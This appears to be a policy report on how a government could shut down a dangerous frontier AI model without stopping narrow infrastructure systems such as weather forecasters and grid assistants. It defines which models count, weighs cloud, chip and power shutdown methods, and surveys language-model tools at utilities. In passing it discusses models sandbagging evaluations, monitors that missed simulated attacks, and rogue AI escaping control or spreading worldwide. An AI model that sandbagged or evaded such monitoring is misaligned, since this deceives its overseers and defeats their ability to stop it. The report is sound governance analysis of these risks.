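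These scores come from existing benchmarks, and the distilled model had learned from a model built to reason step by step, which Llama 3.1 405B was not. The scores don't show that a 14-billion-weight model could run a long cyberattack as well as a frontier model. Erben and colleagues report that smaller models still seem less flexible when reasoning across different subjects. Even so, the comparison is strong evidence that training compute can rank two general models in the wrong order.

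Counting the teacher's computing would not fully solve the problem. Under Erben and colleagues' rules, a developer would count the computing a large teacher model uses to produce training signals specific to the small model, but not the computing used to train the teacher. If the small model learned from ordinary text written by the teacher, the developer would not count the computing used to generate that text, because any developer could reuse it. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the EU AI Act's preamble supports the opposite approach, since it lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count.

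Additional computing at inference has a similar effect. A model can work through a problem at greater length, or try many answers and keep the best, without any change to its weights. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers somebody who uses 100,000 times as much inference computing on a few important tasks and gets the performance of a higher tier of model. It also notes that a given model's gains level off. A model of GPT-4's generation might be unable to use most of the extra computing until researchers found ways to do so.

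*Beyond Training* lists existing compute rules and finds none that attaches a duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a combined measure that adds the logarithms of both kinds of computing, with a weight on each:

score = *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(inference compute)

If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.5, a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP would match one trained on 10²⁶ by using 10,000 times as much inference. These weights are illustrative, and somebody would have to estimate the real ones and keep checking them. A shutdown order would face a bigger difficulty because inference varies from one request to the next. A customer could push a model over the threshold by paying for longer answers, and the model would drop back below it when the job finished.

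The two proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* that prohibit computing above a certain speed set their limits at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP a second, which correspond to 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at peak speed. Inspectors could estimate a building's computing speed by counting its chips, which would be faster than reconstructing a training run, and the limit could also apply to inference. But they couldn't tell from the count whether the chips were running a chatbot or a weather model.

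The third route is better algorithms, which explain how DeepSeek-R1 could come close to the 2025 frontier with less than half of 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek also used about 20% of its compute for training after the main run, which improved reasoning disproportionately. Specific skills can improve with very little extra compute. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion weights whose accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after further training that used about 2% of its original compute.

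### Measured capability

Testing what a model can do avoids these problems with inputs. A study in the European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes a single score built from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They include MMLU-Pro for university-level knowledge, GPQA-diamond for hard science questions and HumanEval for programming. A statistical method called principal component analysis sets the weight of each benchmark by finding the combination of scores that accounts for most of the variation between models. The regulator then chooses a reference model, and any model that scores above a threshold based on it counts as highly capable.

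Neither New England's forecaster nor GraphCast can answer any questions on these benchmarks. A capability test of this kind therefore leaves out narrow infrastructure models, however much computing they used. It also leaves out a protein model that could help somebody design a toxin, because it doesn't measure that ability. A government worried about biological weapons would need a separate test for that ability.

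An evaluator with access to a hosted model could run the benchmarks within hours. Burden and colleagues recommend a set of more than 16,000 questions, which would take less than three hours if each question took a minute and 100 ran at once. Tests of whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack would take longer but are more relevant to the emergency.

A model could also score too high because it had seen the questions in training, or too low because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Burden and colleagues want evaluators to guard against both. Sandbagging is a particular worry here, because a model that was resisting its developer's control could not be relied on to show its full ability. Test results from before an emergency, kept with the developer's compute figures, would be more useful than a test started after the alarm was raised.

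### Breadth of tasks

Burden and colleagues propose measuring generality. They first exclude any model that can't take instructions for a variety of tasks, then test the rest in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A regulator can classify a model as general if its average score reaches a set minimum, or if it passes in, say, three of the four areas.

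The choice of average matters for models with uneven scores. A model that scored 5 in three areas and 1 in the fourth would have an ordinary average of 4 but a harmonic mean of 2.5, because the harmonic mean gives more weight to low scores. Most of the language models in the study had scores even enough that the choice made little difference.

The minimum score matters more. At a minimum of 4.0, OpenAI's o1 passes with 5.33, and the distilled 14-billion-weight model also passes. GPT-4o, which Burden and colleagues treat as an obvious example of a general-purpose model, averages 3.90 and fails. Lowering the minimum to 3.5 includes GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, but also a distilled model with only 7 billion weights. A breadth test isn't designed to identify frontier models, and a shutdown order based on breadth alone would stop many modest chatbots.

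For infrastructure, the initial screening question is the most useful part of the procedure. An engineer can say within minutes what goes into a system and what comes out, and an official can check the answer. The forecaster, for example, takes in temperatures and past demand and returns megawatts. The question would clear most of the narrow models in a control room without anyone needing to know how much computing they used.

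The answer has to describe the model, not just the product around it. A vendor could put a frontier model inside a tool that reads maintenance requests and returns only "approve" or "reject". Operators would see a narrow system, but the model could still write code if someone accessed it another way. Burden and colleagues mention that developers might use cryptographic checks to prove that a general model runs only within one application. Without such proof, it is safer to assume that the model remains general.

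### Models that resist the division

Domain foundation models for time series (sequences of measurements such as hourly sales or river levels) are general in the sense that a single model can forecast electricity demand, road traffic and hospital admissions without separate training for each. Training a model with 200 million weights on 100 billion readings would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the lowest threshold.

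A time-series model might pass the first stage of the breadth test, because Burden and colleagues accept examples as a form of instruction and the model takes its task from the recent readings it receives. It would fail the next stage, because it outputs only numbers and so cannot show that it understands a text. That seems the right result, since forecasting many different quantities does not give a system any means of copying itself or breaking into a network.

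A foundation model for power grids would be similar. It might learn from millions of simulated networks and then estimate power flows, find overloaded lines and predict the effect of losing a plant. It would matter more than a demand forecaster because a utility might rely on it for several jobs, but it would still work only with the grid. A larger version could pass 10²² or even 10²³ FLOP, and a test based only on compute would then group it with a small language model.

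Robot controllers built on language models are harder to classify. Their developers take a model that already handles text and images and train it further to output movements, so that a robot can follow a request such as "close the red valve". If the original model had 7 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, that training took 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Under Erben and colleagues' rules, most of that compute would count toward the controller's total, even if the robot training added little.

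Whether such a controller is general depends on how much of the language model's ability it keeps. Some controllers may still answer questions and write code when somebody connects a keyboard, while others may have lost the ability or have no way to output text. Burden and colleagues count a model as competent in an area if it succeeds in any one of its forms of input and output, so evaluators would have to test the controller with text as well as movement. A controller with a few billion weights would probably not be a frontier model, whether or not it is general. One built on a frontier model probably would be, and an order against the original model might need to cover it even though it does a narrow job in a waterworks.

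### Compute as a first filter

The people who proposed compute thresholds are aware of all these failures. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training compute was the most suitable measure for picking out general-purpose models that deserve "further scrutiny", because regulators can know it before a model's release and it rises with capability. By 2025, Erben and co-authors, including Heim, acknowledged that the link between compute and capability had weakened, but they still found no better measure available before release.

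CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, warns that compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that the EU's wording on training compute must be read very broadly to cover models that get much of their ability from compute used at inference.

*LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), written for a Californian policy group, defends using compute as the initial filter, because it is clear and hard to disguise, followed by capability tests, because they track risk more closely. It also answers the argument from inference by pointing out that, with equal computing at inference, the model with more training compute still tends to do better. That is a good reason to look at the largest models first, but it does not help with a small distilled model that somebody runs for longer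 than usual.

Filtering models by compute and then testing them suits routine regulation, because an agency that misses a model can add it the next month. In an emergency, officials would need the finished list beforehand, and it should name capable models that fall below the compute threshold. Officials could then check the inputs and outputs of unlisted systems to clear the narrow ones.

### Keeping the definition up to date

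Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of drafts, records that the European Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP of training compute as a sign of a general-purpose model. Within months, in July 2025, the Commission settled on 10²³. The earlier figure was very close to the compute used to train GraphCast, though both versions also considered whether a model generates output such as text or images.

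A fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10²⁶. Kumar and Manning projected growth in total AI computing and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶, both with wide ranges. They warn that their database leaves out some models, mostly smaller ones, so the true numbers may be higher.

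A threshold that moves with the frontier would be steadier. Kumar and Manning expect one set at a tenth of the computing used for the largest training run so far to catch 14 to 16 new models a year. Its serious flaw in an emergency is that it would exclude older models that are still dangerous. The computing used for the largest runs has been growing four- to five-fold a year. At that rate, a model that was the largest in the world would drop off the list after about 18 months. It would still be as capable of breaking into a network as on the day of its release, and more people might have copies.

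Erben and colleagues would have experts review the EU threshold twice a year. They would raise it to 10²⁶ now so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They accept that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold and that regulators' limited staff is a reason to raise it. Limited staff matters less for a shutdown, because keeping a model on a list takes far less work than assessing it every year.

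Weil and colleagues think the provision for updates is perhaps the most important part of any AI law, and note that SB 1047's final text allowed little more than adjustments for inflation. They recommend regular reviews by a named body with enough expertise, and a purpose clause that limits what the body may add. The American bill provides for yearly updates but has no such clause to limit them.

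A purpose clause would need careful wording. One of their examples would confine updates to the most advanced models "in at least one domain" and to models that materially increase the risk of a specified harm. That might work for safety reporting, but in a shutdown law the first part would let officials add the most advanced weather model, even though it does not contribute to the danger.

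## Can a shutdown be carried out without stopping narrow systems as well?

A government order to shut down only one frontier model could also stop narrow systems. If the developer switches off the model's service, only the people and products that use the model are affected. If the developer refuses and officials close the building where the model runs, every other program in the building stops too, which could include a weather forecasting system. The effect of an order therefore depends on both its wording and which shutdown method is available in time.

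### Where narrow models run

Small narrow models need very little equipment. If each of the 25 networks in a New England forecasting model has 10,000 weights, as assumed earlier, one run of the model takes about 500,000 operations. The 450 runs that show the uncertainty in a single forecast take about 200 million, which a laptop can do in under a second. An operator can keep a model like this on a server in its own control centre. The model would then keep working if a data centre elsewhere closed, though it might run short of fresh weather data.

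Larger narrow models, and those that vendors sell as a service, often run in the cloud, on computers rented in another company's data centre. A large machine-learning weather model may use the same type of chip as a language model. It also relies on the building's shared power, cooling and network, and on the cloud company's services for checking logins, storing data and starting new machines, as do frontier models sold through the cloud. GIXtools' *Google Cloud outage disrupts over 50 services globally for over 7 hours* lists the service for Google's Gemini models among 54 products that a single fault disrupted in June 2025.

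### From one account to the power supply

The table ranks the places where someone could intervene, roughly from most to least selective. The times are estimates, counted from when someone with authority decides to act, assuming everyone involved cooperates.

| What somebody switches off | Who acts | How fast | Narrow systems that stop too | Dangerous copies left running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's account | Developer, cloud host or the customer's own staff | Seconds to minutes | None, unless they share the account | Any that other people use |
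| One model's service | Developer, and each company that resells the model | Minutes to hours | Only products built on the model | Unreleased, published and stolen copies |
| A developer's whole fleet | Developer | Hours | The developer's own narrow models | Copies that anyone else holds |
| A class of AI chips | Chip owners today, or a licensing authority if the chips had locks | Hours to weeks | Large models that use the same chips | Copies on other kinds of chip |
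| One data centre | Site operator | Minutes to hours | Everything in the building | Copies in other buildings |
| A cloud region (several data centres) | Cloud company | Hours | Everything there without a backup elsewhere | Copies in other regions or with other companies |
| The network | Telecoms and internet companies | Hours to days | Anything that needs remote data or distant users | All of them, though cut off from each other if the measure works |
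| The power supply | Grid operator | Minutes | Everything in the area without backup power | Copies outside the area or on backup power |

Suspending an account does the least harm. Axios describes a product from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, that can halt a single request, session or AI agent, or a whole company's account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs to work. A utility would lose a narrow tool this way only if it had put the tool under the same account as the suspect agent. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff must pause an agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

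But somebody has to notice the activity first. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and the monitoring caught only eight of the 40 every time. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* says that companies have no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Staff who receive an alarm may therefore be unsure whether to stop one customer or all of them.

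Stopping a model's service affects more people but still spares unrelated software. On 27 February 2026, customers using Google's Gemini models through its cloud got more errors than usual for about two hours. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) lists four affected products: the model service, Google's own customer support and two tools for building or assisting call centres. The London power failure described below affected 38 products. A deliberate stop would do more damage than the February list shows, because that fault only raised the error rate and the list leaves out whatever customers had built on Gemini themselves, but the damage would still fall on people who had chosen to use the model.

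A service-level stop would have missed the model behind July's attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released it. To reach unreleased models, a developer has to stop its whole fleet, including internal research. A developer that rents its machines can do this without disturbing other companies, by ending only its own jobs. The harm to narrow systems depends on what else the developer does. Stopping a company that makes only general models would affect few narrow systems. But Google also makes the weather model GraphCast and rents computers to banks, so an order to stop "all of Google's AI" would need to specify which systems it covered.

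### When a London data centre lost power

The amendment NC12 would give British ministers the power to close a data centre. The nearest thing to a trial of this happened by accident on 20 October 2026. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the outside electricity supply failed at a facility in London at 6.53 that morning. The facility hosted one of the three "zones" in Google's London region, which are groups of equipment that are supposed to fail separately. Google recorded the incident as lasting a little over six hours, while ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* gives a figure of about eight.

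Customers of the digital bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or transfer money. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that Revolut's services failed across Europe. Some Lloyds and HSBC customers could not reach their accounts. The courts of England and Wales lost their system for remote hearings. Geo News' *Google Cloud outage* (2026) quotes the Criminal Bar Association's warning that barristers "cannot proceed with trials and other hearings". A family firm in Preston that sells vegetable boxes could not download its orders.

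IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026) reports that errors and intermittent network faults also occurred outside the failed zone, elsewhere in the London region. After Google dealt with the power fault, it gave priority to work that was already running, and customers could still have difficulty starting anything new. A weather vendor that planned to start a spare copy of its model in another London zone might have been unable to.

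Closing a whole region on purpose would be worse, because its zones serve as each other's backup. London is Google's only cloud region in Britain, so a customer that had to keep its data in the country would have no other Google site to move to.

Buying from several suppliers may not help much either, because two of them could easily be renting from the same cloud host. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Khaleej Times' *UK power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupts Revolut banking* (2026), says that only Google, Microsoft and Amazon can handle British businesses' data at the scale they need. After the outage, Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA UK, asked how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one. New England's grid operator could ask the same about its three weather vendors.

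No power grid or waterworks was reported to have been affected. That fits with operators keeping their most important control software on site, and it counts against the idea that closing one data centre would black out a city. It is weaker evidence about a closure lasting weeks, which would outlast the stopgaps that keep an operator running for a morning. But the power failure came without warning, while officials ordering a shutdown could give hosted services an hour to move if the danger allowed it.

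A fault in shared management services can affect a wider area than a fault in a single building. In October 2025, a software defect erased the internet address of an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database service in northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Rented machines that were already running kept working throughout, but customers struggled to start new ones for much of that time. Some customers could not sign in to manage their systems, even in other regions.

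Officials who disabled a cloud company's login or management services to stop a rogue model might fail, because models already running could continue. They could also leave the engineers responsible for narrow systems unable to check those systems or move them elsewhere.

Restarting takes time as well. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the voltage at a Dutch site dropped for three milliseconds in July 2026, and that the cooling failure that followed interrupted three services for almost 15 hours. If officials closed a data centre on a false alarm and changed their minds ten minutes later, its customers could still lose service for most of a day.

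Operators of essential services ought to be ready for a day without the cloud, whatever governments decide about AI. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that counted 18 major outages at four large cloud companies between January and 10 November 2026. Some of the harm from a short, local closure would therefore come from weaknesses that operators need to fix anyway. But accidental outages are a poor guide to closing many sites at once, when the usual response, moving to another region, would fail for everybody.

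### Stopping the chips and sparing the building

Officials could avoid most of the damage seen in London by switching off AI chips and leaving on the ordinary processors that run bank databases and small forecasters. A large learned weather model would still stop, unless officials could approve some work on the AI chips and block the rest.

Barnett and colleagues grade how ready such measures are. They see no technological hurdle to data-centre controls, including kill switches for chips, limits on the connections between chips, and classifying workloads from external measurements. They give controls that are built into chips or rely on software a "low" grade, meaning that not even a working prototype exists. The favourable grade covers both switching chips off and working out what they are doing, though the second is surely harder. They say progress in verification would help decide whether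 any workloads could continue.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls to prevent anyone from training a model above a compute threshold. One co-author is from the campaign group PauseAI. The most ambitious device in the proposal, the flexHEG ("flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. The table gives the paper's estimates of how long each mechanism would take to develop, and the last column applies the mechanisms to a vendor's weather model.

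| Mechanism | What it does | Time to develop | Could an approved weather model keep running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Stops or slows a chip after a set number of operations unless an authority renews its licence | Within a year, using firmware | Yes, if the authority renews the vendor's licences |
| Fixed sets | Limit how many chips can work together | Under a year | Yes, if it needs few enough chips |
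| Model locking | Encrypts weights so that only authorised chips can run them | 1–5 years | Yes, if its own chips have authorisation |
| Tamper-proof FLOP caps | Halt a job that reaches a limit on total operations | Several years | Yes, until it reaches the limit |
| FlexHEGs | Check every instruction and data transfer on the chip | Several years | Yes, if the supervising processor can verify the job |

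Each mechanism could let narrow systems keep running, but only a flexHEG could check what a chip was being used for. A licence applies to the chip's owner, so a weather company with a valid licence could run a language model on the same hardware. Caps and fixed sets are based on size, so a small language model would pass them as easily as a weather model. An authority could send inspectors to the few companies it had licensed, which might be enough for a halt lasting years but would be harder to arrange in an afternoon.

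Offline licensing would also be slow in an emergency. If each licence covered 10²¹ operations, an H100 chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could keep running for up to about 29 days after officials refused to renew its licence. A licence for 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations would expire within an hour, but the authority would have to renew it 24 times a day for every busy chip, and a fault in its own systems would stop all those chips, including the ones running weather models. Al Ramiah and colleagues also rate the firmware version, the only one that could be ready soon, low on resistance to tampering.

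Fixed sets and FLOP caps are much better suited to halting training than to an emergency shutdown. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a limit strict enough to stop a frontier model from answering requests would probably stop large weather models too. Model locking is closer to what an emergency requires because it controls where a finished model can run. But the developer can still run the model on its own authorised chips, and an AI that escaped its developer's control might start on those chips.

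For now, officials would have to contact owners one at a time to stop a class of chips. An up-to-date list of owners would therefore help a selective shutdown more than any device still in the laboratory. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres regularly. They call for international tracking to begin soon, because delay will make it harder.

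### Cutting networks and power

Isolating one site from the network leaves everything inside it running. This would keep a rogue model there from reaching computers elsewhere, but it would also cut off a grid operator from a weather model in the same building. The operator would lose the service just as it would in a shutdown, although the vendor could restore it quickly once officials reconnected the site.

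*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three far wider measures that the United States might conceivably use alone and at short notice against a dangerous system that has already spread around the world: shutting down the global internet, setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue system. Vermeer considers them only for an imminent and catastrophic threat, and excludes local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

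Shutting down the internet would severely disrupt narrow systems, including those that no definition of AI would cover. Vermeer lists industrial control systems, finance, public safety and traffic control among the functions that now depend on it. Grid staff would lose their weather data and much of their contact with neighbouring grids. At best the shutdown would contain the rogue AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate. One government could hardly carry out the shutdown alone, because the network belongs to many companies in different countries. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful.

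An electromagnetic pulse might do more harm to infrastructure than to the AI. Vermeer thinks that the walls of large computing centres could considerably protect the equipment inside, while power lines and the equipment attached to them would be more exposed. He roughly estimates that it would take about 150 nuclear detonations to cover a tenth of the world's land, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack and retaliate. He concludes that a pulse may not be viable, and that officials who can identify specific targets might do better to cut power to a cluster of data centres or to a region.

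Vermeer finds the AI tools relatively more promising but highly speculative. Besides the program for finding and deleting a rogue model, he considers one that would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue system needed. This program could itself escape control, and narrow systems on the same computers, such as forecasting models, would also have to compete with it for processing power.

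Vermeer judges that none of the three would be reliable. His study is preliminary and has a single author, and he says that other options deserve examination. He also chose measures for their global reach and speed, so they were almost certain to be blunt. But nobody has published a more selective method that is proven to work against a system that has spread worldwide.

Cutting electricity can be fairly selective if a utility disconnects one data centre, but much less so if officials cut off a district because they don't know which building to target or its operator won't cooperate. Large data centres and hospitals usually have batteries and diesel generators, but many traffic lights and small pumping stations don't. In a district-wide cut, the traffic lights could go out hours before the model stopped running. Backup power did not keep the London facility running in October, but officials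 could hardly plan on a failure like that.

### Published and stolen weights

Suspending an account, stopping a service and shutting down a fleet all depend on a company that controls the copies and obeys the order, but no company controls every copy of an open-weight model. RAND notes, in its work on loss-of-control incidents, that people can use and modify open models with little oversight, which makes problems harder to detect.

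These copies don't always need a large data centre. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120B in 2025. At four bits each, its roughly 120 billion weights take up about 60 gigabytes, which fits in the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100 chip. Newer models have overtaken gpt-oss-120B, so it is only an example of the scale involved. If an equally compact model turned out to be dangerous, any business or university with one suitable chip could still run it after a country closed all its large AI data centres.

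A government could order everybody who holds a copy of the model to delete it. Organisations with a reputation or an operating licence to lose, such as hospitals and utilities, would be the most likely to comply. Somebody using the model for a cyberattack would have no reason to obey. The order would therefore stop hospitals and utilities from using the model before it stopped attackers, if it stopped attackers at all.

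Stolen weights present a different difficulty. Even if there is only one stolen copy, its location is unknown, and the thief may be in a country that ignores the order. The developer could shut down every copy it runs, and every product that depends on them, without affecting the stolen one. Smith and colleagues report that attribution emerged as a key need for shaping international responses in the RAND exercise on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Until investigators know who is running a copy and where, a government does not know whom to order, negotiate with or disconnect.

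Small narrow systems are protected by running on ordinary computers, but that protection becomes less secure when selective methods fail and officials come under pressure to use blunter ones. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers from monitoring unless sufficiently advanced models have spread or dangerous work comes to need very little computing. They rate the readiness of controls on consumer computers as "low". A government that had lost track of a dangerous model could therefore have reason to restrict ordinary computers but no precise way to do it.

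For infrastructure, the same property is also an advantage, because a utility with its own copy of a model can keep using its assistant when the hosted service stops. Restricting publication would remove that advantage but improve the chance of stopping a dangerous model later without affecting other systems. This tradeoff looks worthwhile for a model that could cause a catastrophe by itself, but much less so for the modest models that most control rooms would need.

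Any decision to restrict a model's weights has to come before they are published, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to limiting the release of models with high-risk capabilities, but they expect securing weights against theft to take significant effort. Designing models to run only on particular hardware would make stolen copies much less useful, but no working prototype exists. For copies already in circulation, Vermeer advises planning with other governments in advance so that each can act quickly on the machines within its reach.

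## Are frontier models becoming part of infrastructure?

The power industry uses language models, but the best-documented ones run on a power company's own computers or on its supplier's. They search documents or advise staff, and most would probably keep working after a shutdown order to the leading AI developers. The named cases here are all from the power industry, so they don't show how far telecoms and water companies have gone.

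In maintenance on an electrical transformer, a model's role could range from office work to physical control. It could find the manual, warn the operator that a nearby line is already out of service, draft the sequence of switches to open, or file the outage request in the company's systems. It could also open the switches itself. If the model stopped while opening them, it might leave the job half done. A person could take over any of the other tasks, though more slowly.

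### Searching documents

Diablo Canyon, the last nuclear power plant in California, has had a generative AI assistant since late 2024. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), called this the first on-site installation of its kind at an American nuclear plant. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) describes how the assistant, Neutron Enterprise, finds and summarises technical reports and regulations. It runs on eight Nvidia H100 chips at the plant, with no cloud access, so that sensitive documents stay there. Atomic Canyon, the start-up that makes it, built its FERMI models to turn sentences into lists of numbers, which lets the software find passages by meaning even when the wording differs.

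PG&E estimates that the plant's staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching for documents, or roughly eight full-time jobs. If the assistant stopped, they would go back to searching several databases and sometimes pulling paper files, and the reactor would run as before. In April 2025 the first users could search only public regulatory documents, and PG&E hoped to add the plant's own procedures later that year.

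An order against frontier models would not affect this assistant, because FERMI is a specialised model and PG&E has its own copy. Even the draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues would probably not affect the assistant's chips, because its rule on declared facilities applies only above 16 H100s. But an order to switch off every chip of that type would stop the assistant.

Atomic Canyon has since launched a second product, NIVA, for the whole American nuclear industry. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that companies including Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, tried it for six months. Atomic Canyon says the launch takes nuclear AI from pilot testing into everyday use, but the launch alone doesn't show how many plants rely on NIVA. The announcement identifies FERMI as the part that retrieves documents, but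 it doesn't name the model that lets users chat about the results. If an outside developer hosts that model, a shutdown order could disable the chat and leave the search working.

### Advising operators

Genie, the outage assistant at the California grid operator, has gone furthest into daily operations. It consists of several agents, programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps. In July 2025 grid staff were testing four of them one at a time. Its maker, OATI, told Latitude Media that it did not want to release one giant system and check it afterwards, because AI can produce plausible falsehoods. *California ISO 2025 year in review*, by the grid operator's chief executive (Mainzer, 2025), still called Genie a pilot at the end of that year.

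Genie was in live use by the summer of 2026, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI and has a product to sell. But he was reporting on a conference panel where an adviser from the grid operator presented the results, so the claim doesn't rest on OATI alone.

The Californian operator coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take power plants out of service and about 200 for transmission equipment, and reviewing a day's requests takes around 40 hours of staff time. Khuhro reports that each night Genie analyses the next day's 500 or more requests in under eight minutes and flags anomalies before the reviewers start work. One agent answers questions about operating procedures, with citations, and another monitors critical outages and alerts staff as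 conditions change.

If Genie stopped overnight, the reviewers would have no report in the morning and would have to do the checks themselves. Forty hours is a day's work for five people, so an operator that still employed all five could keep up, but one that had moved three to other jobs would have to delay requests or check them less carefully. Genie also introduced a display of each area's spare generating capacity. Staff have no older version to go back to, although they ran the grid without one until recently.

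An order to a frontier developer would probably not stop Genie. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan likened Genie's technology to the model behind ChatGPT but did not name the model it uses. OATI runs Genie's language models in its own data centres, and the leading developers rarely let customers hold copies of their best models, so Genie probably uses an open-weight model or one that OATI built or adapted itself. OATI is also very unlikely to meet the cost and revenue tests in the American bill, so the bill would probably not allow an order to OATI itself.

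Similar tools for handling alarms are at an earlier stage. A single grid fault can set off many alarms at once, and operators have to work out quickly which ones matter. EPRI (2026), the American power industry's research institute, has released for public testing a tool called aLLarMa, which answers operators' plain-English questions about alarms with a structured summary. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents another alarm tool, from a US national laboratory, with an AI model that runs on the premises. Khuhro reports that utilities can install some of EPRI's tools with open-weight models when they can't accept any outside connection. Utilities choose local models mainly to protect their data, but these models would also keep the tools running if a government shut down hosted models.

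### Drafting plans

A model that drafts a plan has more influence over equipment than one that answers questions, because a busy operator may approve the plan without checking every step. The examples of models drafting plans are trials and research.

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) is developing an advisory tool to help its control room schedule power stations. Staff now do this a day ahead and again up to four hours ahead. NESO's *Volta* lists a budget of £1 million and dates of May 2025 to February 2026. The roadmap in NESO's *Volta programme* includes "shadowing" in the control room, which normally means a new tool runs on live data alongside staff without its plans taking effect.

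The roadmap describes adaptive machine-learning models and optimisers, which search for the best schedule within set limits. Neither is a general-purpose model, so a shutdown order against frontier models would not affect this adviser, but an order against all AI could stop it. The adviser comes closer to running power stations than any of the language-model tools above.

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government lab, have designed language-model agents for this kind of work. As Khuhro describes the design, an agent would look for overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits, find other paths for the power and recommend an action. It would then run a conventional physics-based program to test whether the grid could withstand further failures after that action. This test matters because the researchers find that language models invent types of data and sometimes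 ignore instructions. They also warn that out-of-date data could lead to wrong answers and possibly cascading failures. If the agent stopped, the operator could still run the physics program but would have to come up with the options to test.

### Working in business systems

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia. A company that wants to connect a power station to it has to file an application, sometimes 6,000 pages long. Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, has built a tool called HyperQ to check that applications meet the rules and to flag errors. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* reports that HyperQ does in minutes what usually takes weeks, but Google sponsored the article, so this is best treated as a sales claim.

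PJM does use HyperQ. *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (PJM, 2026) reports that 715 of 811 proposed projects qualified for study under PJM's new process, and lists HyperQ among the tools that help with large volumes of application data. PJM will evaluate HyperQ's effect throughout this first cycle, so it hasn't yet established how much time the tool saves.

Of the systems described here, HyperQ is the most likely to depend on a frontier model. Google's *Our investment in AI-powered solutions for the electric grid* says that Google Cloud and Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, power Tapestry. PJM's announcement does not identify the model. If HyperQ sends its requests to Gemini, an order to shut Gemini down would stop HyperQ, and engineers would have to check the applications by hand. Studying the accepted projects takes one to two years, so a stop of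 a few days would hardly matter, but a halt lasting months could delay new power stations. PJM already worries that demand is growing faster than supply, but such a delay would not cut off any customer on the day of the order.

Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) summarises a session that the British energy regulator held in February 2026 with an unnamed energy company. The company was testing a generative AI system to sort its old equipment records, fill in missing information and build a structured inventory. It hoped eventually to use the inventory to predict which equipment needed maintenance. Participants worried about relying on language models in other companies' clouds, partly because confidential data might leak.

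Shutting down that model would not remove what it had already written. If it had guessed that a transformer was installed in 1994 when the correct year was 1974, maintenance planners could go on using the wrong date for years after the model stopped, and might leave the transformer in service too long. Participants in the session wanted the records to distinguish authoritative data from the AI's inferences, and to show what the system had changed and why. Such records would also help after an emergency shutdown, when engineers might want to check everything a suspect model had entered.

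NESO's RegNav project is more modest. It is a proof of concept for a language model that would read proposed regulations and draft responses. NESO describes the current process as entirely manual, so if RegNav stopped, staff would go back to drafting the responses themselves.

### Setting equipment directly

None of the named language models controls equipment, and government agencies have advised against the most dangerous form of such control. On 3 December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC issued guidance on AI in operational technology jointly with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance uses the Purdue model, a standard division of industrial systems into layers, to show where each kind of AI is typically found.

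| Layer | What operates there | Typical or possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
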